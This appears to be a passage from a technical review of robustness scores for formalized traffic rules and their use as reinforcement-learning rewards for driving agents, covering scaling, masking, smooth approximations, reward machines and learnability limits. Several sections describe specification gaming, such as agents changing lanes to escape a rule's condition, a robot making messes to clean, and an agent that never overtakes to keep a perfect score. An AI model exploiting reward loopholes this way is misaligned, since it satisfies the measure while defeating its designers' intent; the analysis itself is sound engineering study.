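As the gap shrinks, the score falls until the gap is half the safe distance and then rises again, so a driver 2 m behind scores better than one 8 m behind. This happens because robustness measures the smallest change that would make the formula true. At 2 m, that change is to move the ego vehicle forward 2 m, so that the other car is no longer in front and the rule no longer applies, even though in reality the two cars would collide.

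An engineer can avoid this by treating the condition as a true-or-false statement with an infinite margin. The score then equals the distance margin when the rule applies and is infinite when it doesn't. However, the score gives no warning before the condition becomes true, for instance while another car is drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane.

### Scales that act as weights

The −1 is in metres per second and the −4 is in metres, so they cannot be compared directly. Engineers make such margins comparable by dividing each one by a typical range for its unit. Dividing by 10 m/s and 50 m gives −0.10 for speed and −0.08 for distance, so the speed rule now has the lowest score.

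| Speed divided by | Distance divided by | Speed score | Distance score | Worst rule | 1 m/s counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m | −1 | −4 | distance | 1 m |
| 10 m/s | 50 m | −0.10 | −0.08 | speed | 5 m |
| 69.44 m/s | 200 m | −0.014 | −0.020 | distance | 2.9 m |
| 69.44 m/s | 400 m | −0.014 | −0.010 | speed | 5.8 m |

Gressenbuch and Althoff scale speeds by 69.44 m/s (250 km/h) and distances by 200 m, then clip the results to between −1 and 1. They note that useful ranges usually follow from the vehicle's dynamics or the reach of its sensors. This makes the ranges less arbitrary, but these reasons are unrelated to traffic law. If the distance range came from a sensor that reaches 400 m, the speed rule would instead have the worst score on the same drive.

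The choice of scale can also change which drive a planner prefers. Suppose a second drive exceeds the limit by 3 m/s and always keeps a safe distance. Without scaling, it scores −3 and beats the first drive's −4. With scales of 10 m/s and 50 m, it scores −0.30 and loses to the first drive's −0.10. The scales therefore act like weights in a composite reward, since they determine how many metres of distance count as much as 1 m/s of speeding. They are easier to overlook than weights because they look like unit conversions.

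Multiplying a rule's margin by a positive weight never changes its sign, so a program that only checks whether the rule was kept needs no weight. Weights matter when a planner or training algorithm uses the size of the score to compare violations of different rules. A designer could base the weights on a catalogue of traffic fines, which already puts speeding and tailgating on the same scale, though fines reflect more than danger.

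When a rule combines signals in different units, the signal with the larger numbers can determine the robustness. This is known as the scale problem in the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must drive faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The robustness at each moment is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). At 3,000 rpm and 10 km/h this is max(1000, −10) = 1000, and no speed the car can reach would change it. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times worse.

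Their solution keeps the two scores separate. An algorithm picks one part of the formula at a time, tries to lower its score, and chooses more often the parts where this works well. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) also avoids scales set by the user, but does so with constrained optimization. Both methods suit a search for violations, where any violation will do. A planner that cannot avoid breaking some rule has to compare the violations, so it cannot keep the scores separate.

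### What the minimum leaves out

The combined score of −4 comes from one rule at one moment. It would still be −4 if the driver had kept to the limit throughout, or if the driver had been 4 m too close at all three steps. Engineers call this masking, and Mehdipour and colleagues regard it as the main shortcoming of the traditional score.

Halder and colleagues describe two planned trajectories that pass a broken-down vehicle and cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance. One returns to the lane and the other doesn't, yet both get the same score for staying in lane.

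Masking over time also means that an early violation limits how high the rule can score later. After the second step of the example, the speed rule can't score above −1, however well the rest of the drive goes. The score at any moment therefore depends on the history of the drive, which *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) identifies as an obstacle to using the score in reinforcement learning.

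Researchers have proposed many replacements for the minimum and maximum. The table applies some of them to the speed margins of three short drives.

| Drive | Speed margins (m/s) | Minimum | Smooth minimum (β = 1) | Average violation | Generalized mean (exponent 4) | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly a little too fast | 2, −1, 1 | −1 | −1.17 | −0.33 | −0.76 | 1 |
| Always a little too fast | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −2.10 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
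| Briefly much too fast | 2, −3, 2 | −3 | −3.01 | −1 | −2.28 | 1 |

The drive that is briefly much too fast scores worst by the minimum, ties for worst by the average, and scores better than the constant mild speeder by duration. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whether a short, severe violation is worse than a long, mild one. The legal answer is not always the same. Some German courts excuse brief shortfalls in following distance, so duration matters a great deal for that rule.

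### Smooth scores

The exact minimum has a practical drawback besides masking. Many optimization methods improve a trajectory by following the slope of the score, and the slope of a minimum jumps whenever a different moment becomes the worst. A common smooth version is:

min(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ −(1/β) · ln( e^(−β·a₁) + … + e^(−β·a_m) )

As β grows, the result approaches the true minimum, and its slope changes almost as abruptly. The matching formula for the maximum, (1/β) · ln( e^(β·a₁) + … ), always overestimates the true maximum, which can hide a violation of an implication. If a rule's condition is true by 0.1 and its duty fails by 0.1, the exact score is −0.1, but the smooth score with β = 1 is −0.1 + ln 2 ≈ +0.59, so the violation receives a passing score. With β = 10, the smooth score is −0.03, which has the right sign.

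*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* belongs to a line of work from 2020 that uses approximations that never exceed the exact robustness score, so a trajectory that breaks the rule cannot get a positive score. The approximate score behaves like an average over moments when its parameter is low and approaches the exact score as the parameter increases. However, some trajectories that barely satisfy the rule get a negative score, which makes a planner more cautious than the rule requires.

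*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth minimum called sparsemax, which gives weight only to the worst moments. With its parameter γ set to 4, the margins 2, −1 and 1 produce a score of −1.25. The step at 31 m/s gets three quarters of the weight, the step at 29 m/s gets one quarter, and the step at 28 m/s gets none. The zero weights save computation. In a task with two robot arms, the solver ran up to 27 times faster than with a sound version of the logarithmic formula, meaning one whose positive scores guarantee that the trajectory keeps the rule. Sparsemax only slightly reduces the masking caused by the exact minimum, because moments with margins far above the worst one still don't affect the score.

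### Averages, generalized means and duration

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with averages over all moments and rules. They first normalize the signals to lie between −1 and 1. If any margin is zero or negative, the score of an "and" or an "always" is the average of the negative margins, with positive ones counted as zero:

(1/N) · ( [a₁]₋ + … + [a_N]₋ )

If all margins are positive, the score is a geometric mean, ((1 + a₁) · … · (1 + a_N))^(1/N) − 1. Its sign matches that of the traditional score, and improving the margin at any moment that still counts changes the score. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends averaging to continuous-time signals.

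Averaging dilutes severe violations. If a gap is dangerously short for one second of a hundred-second drive, the violation counts for a hundredth of its size, and for less in a longer recording. Averaging over rules has the same effect. If kept rules score 0, a driver who breaks one rule by 0.4 and keeps another scores −0.2. With eight more rules that the driver also keeps, the score is −0.04. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one specification scores −100 and another 0.1, and the average of about −50 badly understates the violation.

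In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving software, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) also had to choose whether to score clearance to other vehicles by the largest shortfall along the trajectory or by the sum of all shortfalls. The largest shortfall favours drives without any extreme moment, while the sum penalises drives with many small shortfalls. They found that the choice can change which trajectory scores better.

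A generalized mean raises each violation to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. With exponent 1 it is an ordinary average, and as the exponent grows it approaches the worst violation. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) uses this mean to build a smooth score with the same sign as the exact one. However, an engineer can no longer read off from the score how many metres were missing, and someone has to choose the exponent. If the distance shortfalls at three steps are 0, 0 and 4 m, the score is −1.33 with exponent 1, −2.31 with exponent 2 and −3.58 with exponent 10.

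Time robustness measures how long a predicate keeps its current truth value instead of how far it is from changing. It distinguishes speeding for two seconds from speeding for a minute, but not driving 1 km/h over the limit from driving 40 km/h over. Halder and colleagues add the two measures for each predicate, with a weight w on the time part, and keep the exact minimum and maximum everywhere else. A small w makes the planner limit the size of a violation, and a large w makes it limit the duration. They consider w easy to tune because the designer only has to look at the range of one predicate. That seems fair, since a weight within one rule is easier to judge than one between speeding and tailgating, although the law doesn't specify w.

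### Predicates without a natural margin

Speed and distance have obvious margins, but many legal predicates don't. For example, two vehicles either share a lane or they don't. Gressenbuch and Althoff give this predicate a margin by measuring sideways distance. If the vehicles share a lane, the margin is how far one of them would have to move sideways so that they no longer do. If they don't, the margin is negative, and its size is how far one would have to move sideways for them to share a lane.

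Combined predicates are harder to score because they can mix units. The cut-in predicate tests both position and heading, so its score is the smaller of a distance and an angle, which Gressenbuch and Althoff first divide by 20 m and by π. A car that moves sideways at 1 m/s while driving at 30 m/s points only about 0.033 radians away from the lane's direction, which gives a heading score of 0.011. The predicate's score can't exceed that, so an ordinary lane change never scores more than about a hundredth of the maximum, even when the car is squarely between the lanes.

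*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) reports a similar problem with the lane-sharing predicate. The scaling constant has to be large enough to cover vehicles many lanes apart, which is a rare situation, so scores in ordinary traffic cluster near zero. The score also does not account for speed, although a car drifting quickly towards a lane boundary is closer to crossing it than one driving parallel to it at the same distance.

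One approach replaces hand-made margins with a prediction. A program samples 1,000 trajectories that the ego vehicle could take over the next 1.5 seconds and calculates the share of them, averaged over the time steps, in which the predicate keeps its present truth value. The score is close to 1 if the predicate is true now and stays true in most of these futures, and close to −1 if it is false now and stays false in most of them. Because the sampling is slow, a statistical model learns the scores in advance and then computes each one in about 4 milliseconds.

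Every predicate now yields a rescaled probability, which removes the clash of units. In place of the old constants, the result depends on the 1.5-second horizon, on how far the sampled trajectories may swerve or change speed, and on the highD recordings that supply the values for rescaling. A wider range of sampled swerves makes every lane position look less secure. Still, these choices concern how vehicles move, so engineers can test them against data more easily than a conversion factor between metres and radians.

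Lin and colleagues added the score for the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed to a planner's cost function and tested the planner on 100 highD scenarios. With the predictive score, 88.23% of the planned trajectories scored higher than the recorded human ones, compared with 53.95% for the older margins. Each version of the planner was judged by its own measure, so part of this difference may come from an easier test for the predictive score. The average gain over the human drivers was similar, at 51.84% and 48.08%. In one scenario the paper describes in detail, the planner also braked harder with the older margins.

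Some natural margins stop growing even as the violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues score leaving the road by the area of the car outside it. Once the whole car is off the road, this area stops growing, so a car 1 m from the road would score the same as one 10 m away. They therefore add the square of the distance to the road.

### Predicting violations

A robustness score can fall towards zero before a rule is broken, and a program can use this as a warning. If the distance margin at successive moments is 6, 4 and 2 m, a violation is probably close, although the rule has been kept each time. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict violations from the last 1.6 seconds of a drive, including the robustness score of each predicate.

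R_G1 covers every vehicle ahead, but a network needs a fixed number of inputs. Because the rule's score is the minimum over those vehicles, the program can pass on the data for only the vehicle that currently gives the lowest score. Masking also has little effect, because the networks receive the predicates' scores separately and can learn how much each one matters. This makes the choice of scale less important too. For every rule, the best set of inputs included the predicates' scores. Networks that received only the vehicles' positions and speeds did worse on average, perhaps because they lacked information such as the local speed limit.

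The comparison system predicted each vehicle's trajectory and checked it against the formulas. The networks trained directly on violations did better on safe distance and equally well on speeding. On unnecessary braking, they did better up to 2.4 seconds ahead but detected fewer violations beyond that.

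## Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize a number, and robustness rises as a drive comes closer to keeping a rule, so researchers have tried using the score itself as the reward. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained controllers on STL formulas without a model of the system. Most later versions derive from two 2016 papers. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) turned robustness into a reward for every step, while *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gave the whole score once, at the end of each run.

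Both had to deal with the mismatch between robustness, which is set by the worst moment of the whole drive, and a return, which adds up rewards from every moment.

### Adding up margins

In the speed example, the margins were 2, −1 and 1 m/s, and the rule scored −1. If the training program gives the margin as the reward at each step, the return is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. A driver who stays 0.5 m/s below the limit at all three steps keeps the rule but gets only 1.5. A car parked on the same road has a margin of 30 m/s at every step and gets 90.

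| Reward | Margins 2, −1, 1 (rule broken) | Margins 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (rule kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at every step | 2 | 1.5 |
| Negative margins only | −1 | 0 |
| Robustness once, at the end | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change in the lowest margin so far | −1 | 0.5 |
| −e^(−margin) at every step | −3.22 | −1.82 |

Every row except the top one ranks the two drives correctly. The fourth row gives 2 at the first step, −3 at the second (the lowest margin falls from 2 to −1) and 0 at the third, so the sum equals the robustness. The state must then also include the lowest margin so far. Like robustness, this reward does not reflect any later violation that is smaller than the worst one so far.

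Aksaray and colleagues use the last row, with a factor β that makes the worst moment dominate. This row is the sum inside the smooth minimum from the robustness discussion, without the logarithm. Dropping the logarithm doesn't change which of two drives scores higher, and they derive a bound on the resulting loss that shrinks as β grows.

The derivation has a gap because training maximizes an average over many random drives, and the policy with the highest average sum does not necessarily have the highest average logarithm. The problem is clearest in the yes/no version of the reward, which subtracts about 1 for each step at which the formula is false and almost nothing otherwise, so the return is roughly minus the number of bad steps. Suppose policy A breaks the rule for one step on every drive, and policy B breaks it for ten steps on one drive in five. A loses about 1 per drive and B loses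 about 2 on average, so training favors A, even though A never completes a lawful drive and 80% of B's drives are lawful.

### Why the present state is not enough

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. The stop-sign rule R-IN1 violates this assumption. Suppose two cars are stopped half a metre before the line. One has been there for 3 seconds and may go, while the other has just arrived and must wait. Their positions and speeds are identical, so a policy that receives only these has to treat them the same way.

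Such a policy could still leave the length of its stops to chance. If it decides ten times per second and has the same probability of moving off each time, that probability must be about 0.17% for it to wait at least 3 seconds on 95% of its stops. Its average wait would then be almost a minute.

The right action also depends on the time remaining. After another car cuts in, R_G1 allows 3 seconds to restore the safe distance. At the same gap, a driver with 2.5 seconds left can ease off the accelerator, but one with half a second left has to brake hard.

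### One reward at the end

Li and colleagues compute robustness when the episode ends, so they don't have to divide it among steps. The learning algorithm then receives a score for the whole drive, such as −1, but no information about which action was responsible. A one-minute drive with ten decisions per second yields one number for 600 decisions.

The delay did little harm in their simulations. A robot arm with three joints had to reach a goal past obstacles in 200 steps, or visit three goals in a fixed order in 500. They compared robustness with two hand-made rewards, one that gave fixed points for events and one that added up weighted distances. They also trained on the hand-made rewards with an algorithm that credits each action only with the rewards that follow it, which improved learning only slightly. Robustness did about as well as the tuned distance reward on the single-goal task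 and much better on the three-goal task.

Li and colleagues judged all policies by robustness, which favours the policy trained on it. Their test on a real robot, which had to put bread into a toaster slot and open its gripper at the right moment, is more convincing. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper. The team first had to rescale the gripper's signal, which runs from 0 to 100, so that it would not outweigh the distances.

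Even when the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the policy needs memory while acting. Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, give the normalized robustness as a reward once, at step 195 of a small grid game, and use a transformer that receives the ten most recent frames with each observation. They studied the geometry of the network's internal representations, so their results don't show whether the policy learns quickly this way.

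### Storing history or timers

Aksaray and colleagues add the recent past to the state. They use Q-learning, which in its basic form stores one estimated return for each combination of state and action in a table. Their agent had to visit two regions of a 16-cell grid within every window of three steps. Using three-step histories as states increased the number of states from 16 to 676.

After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula on 93.6% of test runs, compared with 73.2% for the policy trained on the yes/no reward. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness rewarding a near miss more than a complete failure. The gap in the derivation may also have contributed.

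The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with one timer for each timed part of the formula. For "visit region A within the next few steps", the timer jumps to 1 at each visit and then counts down. The paper compares the two methods on a grid of 36 cells, with 10,000 training episodes for each method.

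| Steps in the window | Table entries with timers | Training time | Table entries with full history | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,916 | 6 min | 17,000 | 21 min |
| 5 | 8,100 | 18 min | 1 million | 290 min |
| 6 | 11,664 | 24 min | 8.1 million | exceeded the software's array limit |

For the three-step window, the full-history version also needed ten times as much training to reach similar results. The timers work only for formulas with limited nesting, and the rewards have the same gap as in the 2016 paper.

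For a stop sign, suppose a coarse grid distinguishes 100 combinations of position and speed. A three-second history at ten steps per second has 31 entries, so there could be up to 100³¹ histories, although a car could physically produce only a tiny fraction of them. A timer that counts up to 3 seconds while the car stands still before the line, and then stays at 3, has 31 values. Using the timer instead of the history gives 100 × 31 = 3,100 states.

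### Reward machines

A reward machine packages such memory together with the reward. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a function that picks the next internal state from what happens in the environment, and a function that assigns each internal state its own reward function. The learning algorithm receives the internal state along with the ordinary one. A machine for the stop sign, with a clock added, could look like this:

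| Internal state | Event | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopped | Car comes to a standstill before the line | Standing, clock at 0 | 0 |
| Standing | Car moves off before 3 s | Not stopped | 0 |
| Standing | Clock reaches 3 s | Stopped | 0 |
| Stopped | Car crosses the line | Not stopped | 0 |
| Not stopped or Standing | Car crosses the line | Not stopped | −1 |

The penalty comes at the step where the violation happens, which makes learning much easier than a score at the end. The fourth row also fixes a flaw in R-IN1, which lets one proper stop satisfy the rule at every later sign. A machine compiled exactly from the formula would stay in "Stopped" for the rest of the drive.

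Bozkurt and colleagues compile STL formulas into such machines automatically. Their program first translates the formula into an automaton with a clock. Where the formula contains "or", the policy chooses a branch as an additional action. Where it contains "and", the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed. Each copy that needs its own deadline gets a new entry, with its own clock, in a memory list that becomes part of the state.

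At every step the machine gives a reward of r times the share of the copies' total weight that is in an accepting state. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 1 − r per step, so a policy that gets the full reward at every step has a return of r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

A return slightly below 1 is much harder to interpret. If an "and" weights two duties equally, a policy that always fulfils one and never the other can collect about half of the maximum return without ever satisfying the formula.

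The team tested the machines on five simulated control tasks, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. A position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit, and always stay within ±6. The policies trained with the machines satisfied the formula on all or nearly all test runs. Policies that received up to 500 past observations, or used a recurrent network as memory, did much worse once the 30-step deadline applied. They also had a different reward, the robustness recomputed at every step, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better memory from that of the better reward.

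Every moment that triggers a deadline can add an entry to the memory list, so the list can grow without limit. The program caps it at 50 entries and treats anything beyond that as a violation. Dense traffic could exceed the cap, because each car that cuts in starts a separate recovery period. The formulas also contain only forward-looking operators, so an engineer would have to rewrite R_G1 and R-IN1, which use the backward-looking operator "once".

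### Tubes

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the need for history by planning ahead. A separate program first computes a spatiotemporal tube, a region of allowed states for each moment, such that any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube the reward at each step is

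k · (radius − distance from the tube's centre)

with a gain k that the user sets. The policy needs only the present state and the time. A wheeled robot had to stay in one area from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35. Building its tube took about a minute and training about an hour. A cart that had to balance a pole took 25 seconds and 15 minutes.

This reward is again a sum of margins, so a trajectory that leaves the tube can still earn a positive return, for example with margins of 2, −1 and 1. The cart did leave its tube slightly during one interval. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that the policy recovered where an analytical controller might have failed completely. They acknowledge that such excursions could cause collisions, and they leave hard guarantees to future work. For the cart's box-shaped tubes, the reward also adds the margins for position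 and angle, each with its own gain, so the gains act as weights.

Tubes suit tasks with a known timetable. In traffic, it isn't known in advance when a light will turn red or another driver will cut in, so the car would need a new tube each time something unexpected happened. The tube also fixes when the car stops at a sign, which the other methods leave to the policy.

### Escaping the rule's condition

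The score of a conditional rule is the larger of two scores, one for fulfilling the duty and one for the condition being false, so a policy can raise it by pursuing whichever is closer to being met.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives 6 m behind another car, both at 30 m/s, and would have to move 3 m sideways to leave the shared lane. The safe distance is 11.1 m, so the distance margin is −5.1. The score for R_G1 is the largest of −3 (lane), −6 (in front) and −5.1 (distance), which is −3. Dropping back 1 m leaves the score at −3, while moving 1 m sideways raises it to −2. A learning algorithm that follows the slope of the score will therefore teach the ego vehicle to change lanes so that no car is "in front".

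Changing lanes behind a slower car is often sensible and legal. It becomes a problem when the gap in the new lane is short, because R_G1 then requires the driver behind to restore the distance.

Rewarding a policy only when the condition holds and the duty is met creates the opposite incentive, to bring the condition about. Li and colleagues cite the example of an office robot that gets a reward for each mess it cleans up and learns to make messes. A car rewarded this way could gain by seeking out vehicles to follow at a lawful distance. Penalizing violations without rewarding compliance avoids this, but then a car that never moves gets the best possible score.

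When a rule applies only under some condition, something else has to make that condition come true. Bozkurt and colleagues combine their rule about returning to the middle with one that requires visits elsewhere, since otherwise an agent could satisfy the return rule by never leaving. In driving, a reward for progress usually serves this purpose, and the designer has to weigh it against the penalty for violations.

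### What learning can guarantee

Even with a correct reward, training may not find a good policy. The usual standard is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, which requires the algorithm to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials this takes must not depend on unknown features of the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such a guarantee exists for an LTL formula exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. No such number exists for "always" or "eventually" without a time limit.

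Their argument uses two environments that differ in one respect. An agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other environment the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these rare events it can only guess, and the number of trials N must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

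For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown to the agent, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on such environments, and the number of trials they needed rose steeply as p fell.

Rare events matter so much here because the formula covers unlimited time. An agent that keeps choosing the wrong action will eventually fall into the trap, however small p is. Over a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, an event with a probability of one in a million per decision adds at most 0.06% to the risk. A rule that covers only drives up to a fixed length is therefore PAC-learnable, and training in simulators normally uses such drives. The guarantee may still be too weak for a car, because a 0.06% risk per minute is about one violation every 28 hours.

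Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety rules of the form "never enter a bad state". They also showed that a reward machine with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, cannot represent every LTL formula without knowledge of the environment's probabilities. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500, 50 seconds into the drive, receives only 0.0066 of its full penalty. A policy certain to run a red light at that point therefore scores better than one with a 2% chance of running a light at the start. A factor closer to 1 fixes this example, but the problem can recur in another environment.

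Yang and colleagues list several ways around their result. A designer can limit the rule to a fixed horizon, assume a minimum probability for every possible event, accept whatever ε the algorithm achieves, or change the meaning of the operators, for example by discounting. The required assumptions are hard to check for road traffic. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that PAC guarantees for LTL depend on parameters that are typically unknown. It uses a weaker guarantee, under which the policy approaches the best one as training continues indefinitely.

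*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) achieves the same kind of guarantee with much less memory, because it stores one value per state and action instead of a model of all transitions. For the stop-sign example with 3,100 states and ten actions, that is 31,000 numbers instead of 96 million. The method assumes that the environment has no end components, which are sets of states an agent can stay in forever, so the assumption fails if the car can stay parked. These results also concern a finite number of states, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for LTL in continuous spaces as an open problem. A developer who trains a driving policy on a formalized rule therefore has to measure how often the policy breaks the rule, since no theorem yet bounds that rate.

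## Driving agents trained on formalized rules

Several teams have trained driving agents on formalized rules from the German and British traffic codes. They tested the agents in simulators, on motorway recordings, on single camera images and, in one case, on model cars. The rewards differ mainly in the terms they include besides the rules.

### A reward that contains only rules

Li, Patel and Büskens (2024), in *Let Hybrid A* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*, built a reward from two LTL formulas and nothing else:

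- always (not in dense traffic implies in the rightmost lane)
- always (changing lane implies a safe distance to the vehicle ahead)

Traffic counts as dense when a set number of vehicles are within a set distance. At every time step, the agent loses 1 point for each formula it breaks, so the two rules have equal weight.

The agent decides only whether to stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right. A conventional path planner carries out the decision and keeps the car moving, so the agent can't earn a perfect score by staying parked. The team trained the agent on a laptop in about 24 hours, in a simulator where the agent's car drives at 2 km/h and repeatedly comes up behind a car driving at 1 km/h. They then tested the agents on a different simulated map and ran the system on two model cars.

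The best agents made one decision every 300 time steps, about as long as a lane change takes. In the simulated test, they obeyed the keep-right rule in more than 85% of time steps. Agents that issued a new command at every step obeyed it in as few as 78%, because the planner rejected commands during a manoeuvre.

Taken literally, this reward gives the agent no reason to overtake. An agent that stays behind the slow car forever obeys the keep-right rule and never triggers the lane-change rule, so its return is 0, the highest possible. One agent, trained with a less successful method, did almost exactly this. The paper reports that this agent scored poorly on the lane-change rule and attributes the score to the scarcity of lane changes. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a car that never changes lanes satisfies it vacuously.

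### German motorway rules among other goals

Adding other goals to the reward avoids this problem but requires weights. In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that steers and accelerates through six-second excerpts from highD and has to reach a goal position up to 100 m ahead. The reward includes the robustness of R_G1 (safe distance), R_G2 (unnecessary braking) and R_G3 (speed limits), each scaled to between −1 and 1 and multiplied by 0.02. The agent also receives the three scores as inputs.

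The reward has thirteen other terms. Reaching the goal adds 4 points, and a collision or leaving the road subtracts 4. Smaller terms cover steering, heading, closeness to other vehicles and lane changes. Training has four stages of increasing difficulty, and many of the weights change between stages.

The weight on the rules is very small. The team used Gressenbuch and Althoff's scaling, which gives a car that exceeds the limit by 5 m/s a score of −5/69.44 = −0.072. At 30 m/s the car takes about 83 time steps to cover 100 m, so it loses 83 × 0.02 × 0.072 = 0.12 points for speeding over that distance. In the last stage of one training schedule, the penalty for a lawful lane change is 2 points, about 17 times as large.

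Adding the rules helped the agents reach their goals more often and made learning steadier when the stages changed. The collision rate stayed about the same under one schedule and rose slightly under the other, although one of the rules requires a safe distance. Peiss and colleagues measured rewards, arrivals, collisions and departures from the road, but not how often the agents broke the three rules. The agents may have benefited mainly from the extra information in their inputs.

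The recorded traffic also makes collisions more likely than on a real road, because the other cars repeat their original paths and never brake for an agent that cuts in.

### A learned value function for a planner

Huang and colleagues (2025) also use robustness as the reward, and they train an agent to help a conventional planner. Many learning algorithms train two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state, meaning the sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on. Huang and colleagues use the critic's estimate as the planner's cost function, so the planner prefers trajectories that lead to states with high values.

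A learned critic can help because planners look only a few seconds ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing in on a lorry at 14 m/s and the gap is still 80 m longer than the safe distance. A planner with a three-second horizon detects no violation, because the violation is almost six seconds away. A well-trained critic already gives that state a lower value, so the planner can slow down or change lane early.

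Huang and colleagues trained on 100 highD scenarios, with 20,000 time steps for each rule, which would be about half an hour of driving at ten steps per second. The reward multiplies robustness by 10 and adds a progress term with a weight of 8. They added this term because the values fell as the ego vehicle approached its goal.

The fall probably comes from adding up robustness over time. If a lawful car receives 1 point per step, a state 100 steps before the goal has a value of about 100, and a state 10 steps before it has a value of about 10. A planner that seeks high values would therefore avoid reaching the goal. The weight of 8 corrects this side effect, but its size cannot be derived from the StVO.

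Most of the evidence is value maps, which show the critic's estimate for different positions on the road. If the critic has learned the safe-distance rule, the area just behind another vehicle has a low value. These maps can show that a critic has learned roughly where a violation is likely, but not how often the planner that uses it breaks the rule. The critic had trouble learning the rule against passing on the right. That rule applies only while the ego vehicle is faster than a vehicle to its left, which may happen rarely in 20,000 steps.

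### Breaking a rule on purpose

A good driver sometimes has to cross a solid line, for instance to get past an obstacle blocking the lane. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) built 1,000 such scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere on it. The agent receives a small image of the scene from above.

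The rules are three LTL formulas: always avoid collisions, always stay in the lane, and always stay on the road. They enter a reward with these parts:

- A collision costs 1 point, times a scaling factor.
- Each metre outside the lane costs ρ points, times another scaling factor.
- Each metre off the road costs ρ points.
- Each metre driven slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h costs 1 point.
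- Reaching the end of the route earns 60 points in the correct lane and 10 points outside it.

The coefficient ρ is normally 1. When the ego vehicle approaches the obstacle, the program sets it to 0.1, which cuts the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth. The program takes the obstacle's position from the simulator, so the agent does not have to determine whether an exception applies. Bogdoll and colleagues found the values for finishing and for speed through a few experiments.

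They trained two existing learning algorithms, first for 3,000 steps in ordinary traffic and then on the blocked lanes. Agents that controlled acceleration and steering directly failed with either algorithm, and changing ρ made no clear difference. Performance improved greatly when the agent instead chose among ready-made trajectories with different sideways offsets, which the team tested only with DreamerV3, the stronger algorithm. Adding the change in ρ then increased both the distance covered and how often the agent finished successfully, though it still failed in some scenarios. In most failures it returned to its lane too early.

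The size of the rewards may explain why the change in ρ helped less than the trajectories. Suppose the scaling factor for lane keeping is 1 and the agent drives 20 m outside its lane to pass the obstacle. It loses 20 points with ρ = 1 and 2 points with ρ = 0.1. Both losses are well below the 60 points for finishing, so passing is worthwhile with either value. But a half-trained agent hasn't yet learned that finishing earns 60 points. If it stops in front of the obstacle, it loses nothing, because the speed penalty applies per metre driven. The lower ρ reduces the penalty for attempts to pass, which fits the faster learning that the team observed.

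The coefficients are meant to set a priority order, with avoiding collisions above lane keeping. A sum of penalties preserves this order only if the scaling factors are right. With both factors at 1, a collision incurs the same penalty as being ten metres outside the lane near an obstacle, or one metre elsewhere. The paper does not give the factors.

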